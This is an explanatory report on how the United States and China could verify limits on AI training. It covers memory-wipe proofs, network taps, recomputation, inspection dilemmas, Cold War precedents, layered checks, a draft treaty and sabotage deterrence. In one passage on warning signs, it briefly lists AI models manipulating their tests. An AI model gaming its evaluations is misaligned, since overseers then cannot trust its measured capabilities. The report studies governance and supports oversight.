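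### Proving that memory is empty

If a host says that some of its chips were idle, inspectors have no work to rerun, but they could ask the host to prove that it has erased the chips' memory. A hidden training run has to store its half-finished model somewhere, so regular wipes would force it to start again.

*Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey for the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes how inspectors could check that a machine's memory has been wiped. The inspectors send a random number, from which the machine computes enough data to fill its entire memory. They then ask for the contents of random locations and allow about a thousandth of a second for each answer. This is long enough to look up a value but too short to recompute it, so a machine that had kept other data in its memory would fail.

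Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2 gigabytes of working memory. From speed measurements on H200 hardware, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well could take over 24 hours, because they write slowly. The host would also have to wipe all connected devices at once, because otherwise it could move the hidden model between them.

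A 43-minute wipe every week would take 0.4% of a machine's time, and a 24-hour wipe would take 14%. With either, a hidden run on 40,000 chips could never get further than a week's work, about a twelfth of the hypothetical training run. Wiping works only if the host can't copy the model elsewhere first, so inspectors would need the network taps as well.

### How soon the checks could be ready

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. This is clearly true of location, since inspectors who can walk into a building don't need chips that report their own location. Kimpson's experiment suggests the same may be true of power measurement. Scher and Thiergart expected that training would be hard to recognise from power use if a state was trying to hide it, but that this would be more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the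 host's code. Kimpson's method depends on similar access, to record the chips doing permitted work.

Access to data centres helps less with recomputation, because inspectors still need computers that both governments trust to rerun secret work. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" and say that most of the methods they studied need years of research.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover this work too.

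Under these assumptions, they judged that states could not verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres if a deal took effect immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. One way would be to install special verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to examine sensitive records without revealing them. They expected verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years.

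Cankaya is aiming for a much faster option, built from existing components, that governments could install within weeks or months, preferably for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. The proposal is a working draft with many open questions, including how to install the taps securely. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps and recomputation on a single rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

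The number of sites may be as much of an obstacle as the technology. If developers could spread a large training run across groups of 5,000 chips, as Scher and Thiergart fear, a country with 2.8 million chips might have to let inspectors install and guard this equipment at up to 560 sites.

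## Why checking compliance also exposes secrets

If inspectors had equipment in hundreds of a country's data centres, they would learn much more than whether the country was keeping a deal. That country has to assume its rival will use what they learn. A check thorough enough to reassure one government may therefore be too revealing for the other to accept.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because they refuse inspections that would expose their secrets. They don't think fear of secret cheating is enough to explain it, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect. With enough access, inspectors would notice cheating at once, and neither government would need to trust the other.

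### A minimum and a maximum of openness

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can build weapons in secret while the other watches and offers concessions in return for restraint. If the watching state detects a weapons programme, it withdraws the concessions and may respond with an arms race or a war. Spies and satellites give it some chance of detection even if the other state stays closed. Opening up to inspectors raises that chance but can also improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict. For example, inspectors who come to count missiles at a base may also see how to attack it.

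A deal needs enough openness to make cheating not worthwhile, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It also has to meet a security requirement, which is that inspections must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned. If transparency requires more openness than security allows, no deal will work.

The illustrative payoffs used earlier can show how this happens. Restraint was worth 100 and an open race 40. A rival that valued undetected cheating at 150 would comply once the chance of detection passed 38%, and one that valued it at 1,000 would comply at 92%. Suppose satellites and spies provide a 20% chance of detection, and every further percentage point has to come from inspections. Each of those points also makes a race more attractive to the inspecting side, by an amount x. That side will keep the deal only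 while

40 + x × (detection − 20) ≤ 100.

| x | Highest safe chance of detection | Deal possible if 38% is needed | Deal possible if 92% is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | yes | yes |
| 1 | 80% | yes | no |
| 2 | 50% | yes | no |
| 4 | 35% | no | no |

If inspections reveal nothing except compliance, x is zero, and Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a cheater only starts the race that the two states would have had anyway, and its rival sees it happen. This bears on Leopold Aschenbrenner's objection that breaking out of an AI agreement would be too easy. If the honest side detected a breach immediately and could restart at once, it would be no worse off for having signed. But Coe and Vaynman assume that the deal itself doesn't slow the honest side's response, and a long pause in AI development might.

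### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three settings whose arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing UN inspectors. Most of the disputes were over access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not threatened the regime's security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse them,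 and there would have been no war in 2003. That probably goes too far, because Iraq planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have made that harder.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain refused them partly to hide its weakness. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want anyone to see the "bareness of the cupboard". The government worried that France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany, might stop believing in it if it learned of the shortages.

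The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missile launchers in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites. American officials had proposed inspections in 1964, then decided privately that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in American missile plants either. By 1972 satellites could count silos, though not the missiles themselves, so the two countries limited silos and needed no inspectors.

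The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered mobile missiles, which satellites could easily lose track of. The United States at first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. As a treaty came closer, American officials realised that the Soviet Union would have the same right, and they nicknamed the proposal "Fruit Loops" because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see Kellogg's cereal plant. The two sides settled for continuous monitoring at the gate of one factory in each country, along with inspections of listed sites. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that inspectors would embarrass the army by exposing its disorganisation but would do little to weaken the country. Governments can therefore overestimate the harm inspections would do, especially when they rely on advice from the people who would be inspected.

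The three settings show that leaders often worried about giving away secrets, but not that this was always the main obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two governments have to be open to a deal before the espionage problem matters. Vaynman herself argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

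### What inspectors could learn about AI

The most valuable secret in an AI data centre is the model's weights, which are easy to carry. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte disk, and a rival that copied it would have the result of the whole training run. Of the possible checks, rerunning declared work poses the greatest risk of leaking the weights, because the host has to load the real model onto computers that the inspectors have helped to set up.

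An inspector can remember a training method without copying any files. Daley points out that a monitor checking the size of a training run might look at chip utilisation, network traffic and the work itself, and so learn how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

The same records could show which sites do work for the armed forces or intelligence agencies, which could help a rival choose targets for sabotage or attack. They would also expose bottlenecks, such as unreliable chips or a shortage of networking equipment. A rival could then estimate how fast the country could expand if the deal collapsed, and decide which supplies to cut off.

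The United States and China would risk different things. American models are ahead, so American companies have more to lose if weights or methods leak. China would be more exposed by even a simple chip count. American inspectors who read the serial numbers of restricted Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre could trace how the chips got there. Unless the deal protected China against this, Washington could then close the smuggling route and reduce China's supply of chips.

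### Two properties of a technology

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, explain why inspections expose more secrets for some technologies than for others. One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low. The other factor is integration, or how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

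| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | High: space rockets flew from open pads at known sites | Low: a few strategic missions | Limits that satellites could check |
| Nuclear fuel plants | Low: the same plant can supply a reactor or a bomb | Low: mostly power stations and weapons, on isolated sites | Intrusive international inspections |
| Biotechnology | Low: a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons | High: medicine, food and much else | A ban without inspectors |
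| AI data centres | High for the building, low for the work inside | High: customers, research, intelligence and the military | No limits yet |

Inspections of nuclear plants show that states can accept intrusive checks if the inspectors see little else of value. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal their reactor technology. But inspecting a reactor would have revealed little about West Germany's other forces, and could have reassured the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb.

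Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into a "dead zone", their term for the combination of low distinguishability and high integration. They argue that military and civilian AI systems will look alike, and that inspecting one could reveal secrets about many others. They suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead, although a violation would then become known only after it had caused damage.

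Their forecast fits a ban on military AI better than a cap on training. An inspector enforcing a cap needs to know only whether a training run is too large, not whether it is for the army. Daley therefore places large clusters somewhere between silos and biotechnology, because they are big industrial installations with a concentrated supply chain, but permitted and secret work share the same machines.

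A technology can also move from one category to another. Unlike Coe and Vaynman, Vaynman and Volpe credit the 1972 missile agreement mostly to changes in the missiles, which had moved into silos and no longer looked like space launchers. Governments might do something similar with AI by allowing large training runs only at dedicated sites that serve no customers and do no intelligence work. Inspectors at those sites would see fewer unrelated secrets. They would still have to confirm that nobody was training large models anywhere else, but a crude check, such as a limit on the connections between groups of chips, might be enough.

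### How the problems feed one another

Daley argues that solving one part of the problem can make another part worse. Suppose China, afraid of spying, gives inspectors only weekly totals of chip use. American analysts can't rule out that a training run is hidden in the totals. Opponents of the deal in Congress cite this doubt and demand a log of every job. The logs would reveal how Chinese laboratories work, so Beijing becomes more afraid of spying and offers less. The two governments end up further from a deal, even though each responded sensibly to the other.

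Better analysis extracts more evidence from the same data, but it also extracts more secrets. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warned that technologies that improve monitoring don't always make arms control easier. Daley thinks AI makes this problem worse. An analyst could work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are from a series of harmless-looking reports, especially by combining the reports with satellite images and job advertisements. The recipient can also store the data until better software arrives, so a careful government will judge each disclosure by what future software might extract from it.

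In the illustration above, suppose x is 2, so detection of up to 50% is safe. Now suppose new software doubles the detection inspectors get from a given amount of access, but quadruples the advantage the same access gives their government. Then x rises to 4, the safe maximum falls to 35%, and a deal that needed 38% detection is no longer possible.

The effect depends on which data the software helps analyze. If it got more out of satellite images and customs records, the chance of detection without inspectors might rise from 20% to 40%, and the same deal would need no inspections. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman list better sensors among the things that make arms control easier. Daley's warning applies mainly to limits that outsiders can't check for themselves, which probably include a cap on training runs.

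He supports the argument with the history of nuclear arms control, and there is no AI agreement to test it on. The cycle reversed in the INF negotiations, where the United States asked for less access once it had to grant Soviet inspectors the same access. Reciprocity gives the side demanding more inspections a reason to stop, though it may not restrain politicians who would be happy to see the deal fail.

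Daley proposes to slow the cycle with what he calls filterability. The system would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore what they weren't meant to see. The host could also check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. He regards it as conjecture that anyone can do this for AI against a hostile state.

### Answers that reveal only yes or no

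The best precedent is the INF Treaty. It allowed the Soviet Union to keep making the SS-25 missile but not the SS-20, and the Soviet Union had made both at the same factory. The missiles had identical first stages, and the Soviet Union didn't want Americans looking inside the canisters. Coe and Vaynman explain that American engineers therefore designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured only enough of the second stage to tell the two missiles apart. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors stayed outside the factory for two decades. The arrangement worked between hostile states, although the Soviets later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

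A more general method is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes such proofs for language models. A trainer commits to a set of weights and proves that they achieve a certain result on a public test, and the auditor learns nothing else about them. The trainer has only a negligible chance of passing with other weights. But the proof covers only the weights the trainer declared, so it can't show that there is no second model.

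Such proofs also cannot cover every computation efficiently. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites earlier results showing that a computation that relies on an outside source of information cannot always be checked quickly, even when privacy is not required.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. At a million answers a day, a site would take about 22,000 years to leak a one-terabyte model, so the weights are safe as long as the equipment sends nothing else. Bottlenecks are harder to protect, because the number and timing of the answers may show how much work a site is doing and when it stops. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six limited verification tasks, which is far short of doing so for a whole inspection system facing a state.

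Nuclear researchers have developed physical versions of zero-knowledge checks for warheads, but a proof about declared warheads can't show whether others are hidden. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes tracking warheads with encrypted records, but as a complement to on-site inspections.

### Equipment that both sides have examined

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a working example among friendly organisations. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed that they could inspect code together and then run it on private data from several organisations, without any of them seeing the others' data. Such experiments rely on technologies like confidential computing, in which a processor hides data even from the machine's owner.

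This protects the inspectors' secrets as well as the host's. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a host that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass.

Harack thinks the method is good enough for commercial models today but would not rely on it to keep state secrets from the United States or China, because its designers never meant it to resist either country. Scale is also a problem, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judged the technology, as of April 2026, better suited to tasks on a single chip than to certifying a whole frontier training run.

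A jointly guarded data centre or Cankaya's duplicate computers would reduce the need to trust anyone's chips, but rivals have not yet tried either.

### Managed access and neutral inspectors

Under managed access, the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see during a visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and switch off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns by other means. This would work well for counting chips, since inspectors can count covered racks with the screens off. It helps much less with checking which program the chips ran, because the host wants to hide that information.

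*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* suggests that, for data centres, the two sides agree in advance on steps of increasing disclosure. If a result were unexplained, inspectors would look more and more closely until they could attribute it to a fault or to cheating. Most secrets would stay hidden most of the time. But a government could exploit the procedure by treating every technical fault as a reason to see more.

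The convention's strongest form of managed access is untested, because no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Uppsala University (2026) attributes this to states' reluctance to accuse a country that has a powerful protector. It proposes that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. Governments would then not have to make an accusation, but each false alarm would let inspectors into a compliant site.

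Neutral inspectors could in principle avoid the problem by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this works only if both sides trust the inspectors to report violations and to keep out spies. The UN inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be neutral, but the United States reportedly used them to spy.

Rivals have seldom used outside inspectors in agreements between two countries. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification arrangements in 31 agreements. In the bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. In the agreements with more members, an international or other outside body did the inspecting in almost half of the arrangements.

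*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its proposed treaty would create an international technical body but require it to give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered. The two governments could then judge the evidence themselves instead of trusting the body's verdict, but each would also receive whatever the inspectors had learned about the other's data centres.

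## The case that partial verification plus intelligence is enough

A government that refuses to open its data centres completely might still accept limited checks, and its rival's intelligence services would keep watching in any case. Supporters of this arrangement argue that monitoring only has to catch violations large enough to matter, early enough for the other side to respond. Specialists call this adequate verification.

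On this argument, an agreement can work even though some cheating will succeed. If a state secretly trains a small model that gives it no advantage, it has broken the agreement, but its rival is hardly worse off. The danger is that the state could keep cheating unnoticed until it had gained an advantage its rival couldn't undo.

### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American officials developed this standard while defending nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced the first two, known together as SALT I, in May 1972. One limited missile defences, and the other froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, leaving the United States with 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union with about 1,600.

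Neither country admitted inspectors. Each relied on its national technical means, mainly satellites. They agreed not to interfere with these or use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede verification, and they set up a commission where they could raise suspicions in private.

Satellites were enough because a violation that mattered would have been large and slow to carry out. A silo took more than a year to build. A hundred extra silos would have added only about 6% to the Soviet total, and the United States could still have retaliated from its submarines. The commission was useful too. In 1973 American satellites photographed silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases. The Soviet Union said they were launch-control posts, and by 1977 the United States had seen enough evidence to accept this explanation.

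The 1972 SALT I agreement limited only what satellites could count. It froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union fitted several warheads to each missile and together added thousands while the agreement was in force. A cap on chips would leave a similar gap, because developers could keep improving their algorithms.

In 1979 Defense Secretary Harold Brown defended the SALT II treaty before the Senate. He said verification was "adequate" if the United States could identify evasion large enough to pose a significant risk, and do so in time to respond. The Reagan administration thought the term had been used to excuse too much Soviet cheating and demanded "effective" verification instead.

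"Effective" verification turned out to mean much the same as the earlier standard. In 1988 Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, told the Senate that verification was effective if, should the Soviet Union exceed a treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States could detect it in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. Four years later Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations. Detecting such patterns would matter for AI, since a state could divide a large project among many small sites.

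All these definitions depend on knowing which violations are significant. Nobody can yet calculate the effect of a hundred thousand extra chips the way Cold War analysts could calculate what a hundred extra missiles would do in a war.

### How weak checks combine

Suppose a state builds an undeclared data centre. Satellites have a 50% chance of finding it, chip tracking has a 40% chance and informants have a 30% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

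0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%,

so together they catch 79% of such violations, although none of them catches more than half.

A clever violator will look for one deception that defeats all three. It might put the chips inside an existing weapons factory, order them through a military supplier and staff the site with closely watched soldiers. If such a deception has a 30% chance of working, the combined detection rate falls to 0.7 × 79%, or about 55%.

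| Checks in place | Chance that one deception defeats them all | Combined detection |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0% | 79% |
| Three | 30% | 55% |
| Three, plus a fourth that catches 50% | 30% | 63% |
| Three | 10% | 71% |

Adding a fourth check helps less than making it harder for one deception to fool the first three. If there is a 30% chance that a single deception fools every check, adding more checks cannot raise the chance of detection above 70%.

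Under the earlier illustrative payoffs, a 55% chance of detection would be enough to deter a rival that gains only moderately from cheating. It would not satisfy a government that expects cheating half the time, which needs 62%. If missed cheating would be decisive, that government needs 95%, so the chance that one deception fools both verification and intelligence has to be below 5%.

The checks also have to cover the same way of cheating. Suppose inspectors would catch 99% of forbidden training in declared data centres but only 40% in undeclared ones. A sensible violator would build an undeclared one, so the system's real detection rate would be 40%, and more checks at the declared sites would not raise it.

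### Six layers

Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND and four colleagues built this weakest-link rule into the most detailed design so far, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They divide the task into four claims that inspectors must confirm: the host did the AI work it declared, that work followed the rules, the declared data centres did nothing else, and there are no large undeclared data centres. They propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four.

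| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness | What can make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Smallest margin of error | Design flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture | Separate devices from trusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Power sensors and reruns |
| Power sensors, with reruns of declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Imprecise, so small violations fit within the error | Records signed by the chips |
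| Whistleblower programmes | Nearly ready to use | A state may involve only a few loyal people | Technical checks |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | People can rehearse lies | Technical checks and intelligence |
| National intelligence | Needs no consent | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Inspections |

The staff-based layers also protect the technical ones. A state that wanted to plant a flaw in its chips would have to change the design at the factory, and anyone who knew about the change could report it. An expert with experience in chip manufacturing told the researchers that many people in the company would normally know about such a change.

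OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4. If each had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or 94%. For a team of 30, it is 26%. The 1% is invented and probably too high for a closed state, as the long secrecy of the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests. Baker, Kulp and colleagues also expect these layers of verification to weaken as AI takes over engineering work and projects need fewer people.

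The technical layers were far from ready when they published the design in 2025. Their list of missing research includes:

- tests that show whether a host has written its code and data to fool inspectors who rerun a sample
- a way to tell from the traffic between chips that they ran only the declared job
- better estimates of the time and power a job should take, so that hidden work stands out
- chip security features that outside experts have tried to break, and a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design
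- tamper-proof server enclosures, and small data centres that both sides can guard

If chips needed new security features, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The researchers found that little or no work was being done on most of these problems in early 2025. The 2026 experiments with power probes and designs for network taps have since begun to address some of them, but nobody has tested a full set of layers against a determined state.

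In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western scholars, also combine methods of differing maturity. They sort the methods into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and treat the three as complementary. They say that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing.

### A draft treaty

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². The two countries would each have a veto over the coalition's technical body. The ban is strict enough to cover a training run like that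 of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and his colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites. Inspectors would count the chips there and check how they were being used. If the inspectors couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

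The treaty relies on intelligence mainly to find chips outside those sites. Governments would combine spying with sales records, police work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. According to the draft's commentary, 100,000 chips in one place would be easy to find, and intelligence services could probably find 10,000. It is uncertain whether they could find 1,000, and finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

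This leaves a gap, because at the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 hidden H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. But Scher and colleagues set the limit below the size at which they expect models to become dangerous. A violator would have to go far beyond it to gain much, which would take more chips or more time. Setting the limit this low is one way to make imperfect detection good enough.

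### Borrowing from the fight against financial crime

Wagman likewise thinks perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying becomes the rational choice. Under her deal, the two countries would agree in advance on warning signs and on what each must slow or pause when those signs appear, rather than set a permanent speed limit for AI. The signs include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in the use of chips.

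An outsider could observe only some of these, such as a jump in chip use, so the deal would still need inspectors, or evaluators whom both governments trusted.

In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) thinks finance is a better model for AI than nuclear weapons, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. She used to chair a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. She proposes shared rules for risks that everyone recognises and criteria that judge results instead of technical methods. Panels of public and private experts would assess companies and states. Those that complied would get market access and cooperation, and the rest would face rising costs. She considers an understanding between the United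 States and China essential but wants a wider coalition, such as the G20, to put pressure on both.

The financial system shows that such pressure can hurt. FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, and the economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated for the International Monetary Fund in 2021 that listing cuts a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. The pressure is much less reliable against a major power. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but rejected several Ukrainian requests to blacklist it. FATF also evaluates each country only once every several years, while a large training run can take weeks, so an AI version would have to depend on companies reporting suspicious activity as it happened, as banks do.

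### Espionage and the threat of sabotage

Deterrence is a different approach that needs hardly any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Spies would detect the project, and a rival state could then disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb the data centre.

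They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend that states build data centres far from cities, let each other see some of what happens there, and explain in advance how they would escalate. So even this strategy includes a little voluntary verification.

MAIM is partly an answer to Fred Iklé's question of what happens after detection. A government that catches a cheater can stop it directly instead of rebuilding its own AI programme and hoping to catch up, so a credible threat to do this raises r, the chance of an effective response. But a government may not carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It had good evidence of the programme and far stronger forces but held back, and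 China tested a bomb in 1964.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sympathetic to deterrence because deterrence slows both sides. But it warns that sabotage could escalate into a military conflict, and it doubts that deterrence could halt AI progress permanently. If states learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, which would make the situation dangerously unstable.

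Sabotage also requires better evidence than inspection does. Asking for a visit because of a false alarm causes some embarrassment and perhaps exposes a few secrets, but bombing a data centre may start a war over a site that was serving customers. Without a deal, the two sides also haven't agreed what separates a normal project from one that justifies an attack. An agreed limit and some inspectors would make the threat of sabotage safer to rely on, so MAIM works better as a backup to a restraint deal than as a replacement for one.

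### Objections and replies

Sceptics argue that in AI, unlike with missiles, a modest secret effort could produce a decisive breakthrough. Scher and colleagues themselves name covert state projects as one way their treaty might fail. Supporters of partial verification reply that a hidden project would be seriously handicapped. It would have fewer chips and fewer people, and research by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggests it would gain less from new algorithms than a large developer would. This is probably true of AI as developers have built it so far, but it would stop being true if someone found a method that needed much less computing.

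**Limits go out of date.** Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms shrink the cluster inspectors must find to a third of its size each year. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. Their draft treaty therefore lets its technical director lower the limits immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China must both approve the change. It also bans research that would make models more efficient. Inspectors would check this partly by interviewing researchers. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the necessary skills.

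Baker, Kulp and colleagues doubt that any deal can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against them, and would restrict chip production or large experiments only if those defences took longer than expected. This is easier to achieve, but such a deal gives governments time to prepare without preventing the technology from spreading.

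Governments can't always publish what they know, because proving an accusation may expose a secret source, and other countries then have to take the accuser's word. The usual solution is to use intelligence to choose where inspectors look. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed a secret Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow, which they had been watching for several years. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the following month, before the plant was operating, and confirmed that it existed.

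Fordow is a good precedent for combining partial verification with intelligence, but the American, British and French governments could wait to act because the plant took years to build. With a training run, they might have weeks. A challenge inspection would have to follow the intelligence almost immediately, before the host could move the model or erase its records.

**Detection may come after the model exists.** A finished model is a file that a violator can copy to secret locations, so neither inspectors nor saboteurs can be sure of destroying every copy. Supporters can answer that a model is of little use until someone runs it, and running it on a large scale takes chips that monitors might notice. That answer works if the advantage comes from something like automating a large part of the economy, but not if the violator can get what it wants from a few thousand chips, for example by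 using the model to design a weapon. Scher and colleagues conclude that a deal has to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, since controlling how people use finished models would require much more intrusive checks.

### How large a violation, and how much warning

To put rough numbers on these objections, suppose governments usually find a hidden project within 26 weeks and need another six to confirm the evidence and act. The case for partial verification then holds only if the violator needs more than 32 weeks to finish a training run that matters. The table gives the largest number of hidden chips that would leave the other side that much time, assuming that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and that the computation required falls by two-thirds each year.

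| Smallest run that would matter today | Now | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 129,000 chips | 14,000 | 1,600 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 13,000 chips | 1,400 | 160 |

If only a run of 10²⁷ operations matters, the case is fairly strong today. Intelligence services should be able to find a site with 129,000 chips, though a state could also spread them over many smaller sites. In two years they would have to find 14,000 chips, which is still likely according to the draft treaty's commentary. In four years they would have to find 1,600, and no one can be sure they would succeed. If a run of 10²⁶ operations is enough to matter, the number of chips needed is already close to the smallest number they could probably find, and it would fall below that within two years.

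Counting chips alone wouldn't provide this assurance, because 129,000 chips are less than 5% of China's estimated stock and less than 1% of America's, well within the margin of error of public estimates.

Faster detection would help only for a limited time. Finding hidden projects in 13 weeks instead of 26 would let governments tolerate about 70% more hidden chips, which would make up for only six months of progress in algorithms. Slowing that progress would help more, but limits on research are among the hardest parts of any deal to verify. A short agreement, renewed only if detection has kept up, would not need faster detection or limits on research.

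## How inspection disputes shaped the nuclear test ban, 1946 to 1963

In January 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on whether to allow three or seven foreign inspections a year in each country. That summer they banned only the tests they could detect without inspectors. Their seventeen-year dispute is a useful case for studying how verification determines what countries can agree to, because seismologists later learned how well the proposed checks would have worked.

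### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations' new Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, and license the rest. This would make inspection simpler, because anyone else running a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever they said the plant was for.

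Baruch cared as much about punishment as about detection. He estimated that a country seizing one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted punishment to be quick, and he wanted to stop any great power from using its Security Council veto to protect a violator. In the terms used earlier, he wanted to raise r, the chance of an effective response.

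Under the plan, the United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of its existing ones only once the control system was working. According to the IAEA, the official report behind the plan made finished weapons the last thing to hand over, after know-how, plants and nuclear material. The authority's first task would have been to survey the world's uranium, so foreign staff would have entered the Soviet Union long before the Americans gave up any bombs.

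Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. His draft convention, reprinted in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986), would have banned atomic weapons at once and required their destruction within three months. Each state would then have passed laws to punish violators at home. The draft provided for no inspectors. In July Gromyko told a UN committee that the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated", according to a newspaper report from the time, *Atomic Energy Control* (Papers Past).

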